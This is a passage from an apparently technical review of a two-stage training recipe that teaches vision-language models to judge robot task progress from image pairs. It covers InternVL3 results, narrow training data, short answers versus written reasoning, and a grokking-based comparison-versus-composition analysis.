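A recipe that works on one model may not work on another. Yang and colleagues therefore put InternVL3-8B through both stages and tested it on task progress. The table gives accuracy in per cent, by the number of retained frames between the images:

| Frames apart | Untuned InternVL3-8B | After both stages | Qwen2.5-VL-7B after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 47.7 | 53.9 | 82.4 |
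| **6** | 50.6 | 63.5 | 84.8 |
| **7** | 49.4 | 62.5 | 86.2 |
| **8** | 47.9 | 61.1 | 87.1 |
| **9** | 47.1 | 60.4 | 87.7 |
| **10** | 48.7 | 61.8 | 88.6 |
| **11** | 48.9 | 62.9 | 88.6 |
| **12 or more** | 51.0 | 59.9 | 88.7 |

The recipe improved InternVL3-8B at every gap, by about 12 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that the recipe isn't specific to Qwen, and attribute InternVL3's lower scores to a lack of time to tune the training. That is plausible, but without knowing how much data or computation they used, we can't tell whether InternVL3 would catch up with more training or has reached its limit.

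The scores are less encouraging when broken down by the gap between images than on average. Qwen improves as the gap grows, as a model that detects real changes should, but InternVL3 peaks at 6 frames and drops to 59.9% at 12 or more. A strong preference for one position could produce this pattern by hiding some of InternVL3's skill, as it did for Qwen early in the label stage. Separate forward and reversed scores for the fully trained InternVL3 would show whether this happened, but the study reports only combined scores.

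The study has no InternVL3 model trained on labels alone for comparison. The researchers did lightly fine-tune one on a small set of reasoning examples while choosing a base model. It averaged about 50%, no better than chance, but its scores look like fractions of very small samples, and its training was too limited to stand in for the full reasoning stage. The gain from the full recipe is therefore stronger evidence for training on robot data in general than for putting the reasoning first.

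### Narrow data

The STCR examples all come from one collection of robot videos, one teacher model wrote their descriptions, and the task is always to pick the image closer to completion. Results from other spatial training suggest that such narrow data limits transfer.

*Scaling Spatial Intelligence* reports the clearest comparison, testing ten copies of InternVL3-8B, each trained on a different dataset, on five spatial benchmarks. Six of the ten had a lower average score than the untuned model. The copy trained on VSI-590K, a dataset of questions about indoor videos, rose from 42.1% to 64.0% on VSI-Bench but fell from 41.5% to 26.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene. In another experiment, training on spatial relations improved that skill by 18.7% in relative terms but lowered perspective-taking, a closely related skill, by 19.2%.

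Mixing many sources worked much better. On MMSI-Bench, InternVL3-8B went from 28.0% to 36.0% with 1 million varied examples and to 43.3% with 8 million. The STCR model gained 3.7 points from roughly 30 million examples. The comparison is uneven because the varied data included skills that the benchmark tests, while the STCR data wasn't meant for it. Still, the InternVL3-8B results show that a model of this size can improve a great deal on such questions, so the benchmark's difficulty alone can't explain the small STCR gain.

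A small, varied dataset can improve a model more than a large, repetitive one. Zhang, Jia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,900 varied questions, many of them hand-written, and its average score on their benchmark rose by 7.8 points. Training on 200,000 questions made from templates raised it by only 1.3 points. The smaller set had an advantage because it was made for that benchmark. However, adding it to another training recipe also raised the score on a different benchmark, VSI-Bench, from 41.7% to 43.7%.

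Yang, Xu and colleagues blame templates for the weak results of earlier spatial fine-tuning on their benchmark. They compared three of these fine-tuned models with the corresponding base models, and found that two had gained about 1 point and one had lost 1.8. Compared with those results, the STCR gain is fairly good for a model trained on a single question.

The model could also fail because of a habit it inherits from its teacher. Suppose Seed1.6-Pro tends to treat an open gripper as a sign that a step is finished. The consistency filter wouldn't catch this, because the teacher would choose the same photograph in both orders. In the label stage, the order of the frames would correct the habit wherever it led to wrong answers in the training tasks. But nothing would have corrected it for an unfamiliar task, such as one where the robot has to keep hold of a lid. Training a second model on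 another teacher's descriptions would help to show whether the model inherits such habits, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

### What short answers leave out

In the label stage, the model also practises giving only short answers. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple found that training a VLM on short answers did not generalise well to reasoning tasks that need more detailed responses. They then fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by GPT-4o. Finally, they had it write its own reasoning chains, sorted these by whether they reached the known short answer, and trained it to prefer the ones that did. This improved both its written reasoning and its direct answers.

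Their order is close to STCR's, with written reasoning first and cheap labels afterwards. But they used the labels to choose between written chains of reasoning, so the model kept writing out its reasoning throughout training. In this respect their method resembles outcome-reward training.

Their result concerns models that hadn't learnt to write much reasoning. The STCR model had learnt to, and was then trained on millions of examples without any. It may have kept the ability, since Park and colleagues' puzzle models could still transcribe an image when prompted, although their training still included some transcriptions. Yang and colleagues report only the accuracy of the final model's verdicts, so we don't know whether the model can still describe a pair of photographs correctly. That would matter to anyone who hoped to use it for most decisions without written reasoning, which is faster,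 and ask it for an explanation when something went wrong.

Verdicts alone also overstate how well a model reasons. Yang, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check models' written reasoning against human solutions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right option on 30.7% of questions, but its reasoning was right on only 21.5%. The reasoning figure is approximate, because GPT-4o identified the type of error correctly only 78% of the time in a trial. Still, with four options, many right answers evidently come from bad reasoning or luck, which readers can't detect when a model gives only the option.

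Shorter descriptions may transfer as well as longer ones, or better. *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* compared several kinds of written reasoning in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mazes, using fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Longer and more visual reasoning sped up learning but hardly raised final accuracy. The reasoning that generalised best to mazes of other sizes gave little more than the coordinates of the path. For the shirt, the equivalent might be the positions of the hem, collar and gripper instead of a paragraph about each image. This is a reason to try shorter descriptions in the first stage, but the maze models still wrote their coordinates when tested, so the result isn't evidence about a model that later stops writing descriptions.

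### Is judging progress a comparison or a composition?

Research on text models suggests that some kinds of silent reasoning transfer to new cases much better than others. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied two kinds, comparison and composition. In a comparison, the model has learned that Ana is 41 and Eva is 38, and has to identify who is older. In a composition, it has learned that Ana's sister is Eva and that Eva lives in Porto, and has to identify where Ana's sister lives.

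The models learnt to do both composition and comparison without writing any steps, but only through grokking, in which training continues long after a model has memorised its training examples, until it starts to generalise. On out-of-distribution examples, comparison still worked but composition failed.

The order of the lookups may explain this. A model can retrieve both ages at the same time, in the same layers, and compare them afterwards. But to find where Ana's sister lives, it must first retrieve "Eva" and only then look up her city. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) notes that standard transformers typically retrieve stored facts in their shallow layers. By the time the model has identified Eva, it has passed the layers where it could have looked up Porto.

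One remedy is to share parameters across layers, so that later layers can retrieve the same facts as earlier ones. These transformers can learn to combine facts in ways they haven't seen. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* reports that even their reasoning may transfer less well to new facts than expected. It also reports that, on familiar data, models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. The extra training mainly connects memorised facts to an existing path.

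On the surface, a task-progress judgement is a comparison. Write v(x, g) for how far image x has got towards goal g. The right answer is image 2 when

v(x₂, g) > v(x₁, g)

The model can work out the two values in parallel, as with the two ages. If it can do so accurately, Wang and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect the final step to transfer to new pairs.

Computing v is harder than comparing the results. An age is a stored fact, whereas progress depends on both the image and the goal. Suppose one photograph shows four plates in a dish rack and another shows two. The rack with four plates shows more progress if the robot is loading it, but less if the robot is emptying it. These tasks are common enough that a model can learn from labels whether more plates mean more progress. But suppose the instruction is to leave one plate for each guest, and a third photograph shows three guests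 at the table. The model then has to count the guests, work out the target number of plates, and measure how far each rack is from that target. Each step needs the result of the one before, so v is now a composition of several steps.

This suggests that the STCR model should do well on new recordings of familiar tasks and worse when the goal is new. Results from other models also suggest this. VLAC, another progress model, did far better on unfamiliar datasets once it had seen an example video of the task, and some robot policies lost most of their advantage on varied tasks when they stopped writing their steps.

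The outside benchmarks fit this only loosely. On MMSI-Bench, the STCR model improved on relative position but barely improved on questions with several steps, from about 51 correct answers out of 198 to 54. But many of the position questions require more than a comparison, because the model has to reconstruct a scene from two viewpoints. On CV-Bench, the model got better at judging which object is nearer the camera but apparently got worse at judging which is nearer another object, although both tasks are comparisons.

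The analogy also has limits. Wang and colleagues worked with facts that a model had memorised as text, while the STCR model has to read its values from photographs. If it misjudges a hem, its answer can be wrong even when its comparison is correct. Wang and colleagues also saw silent reasoning emerge only when training continued long past the point of memorisation. The STCR model's accuracy was still rising when its labels ran out, so there is no sign that it had trained that long.
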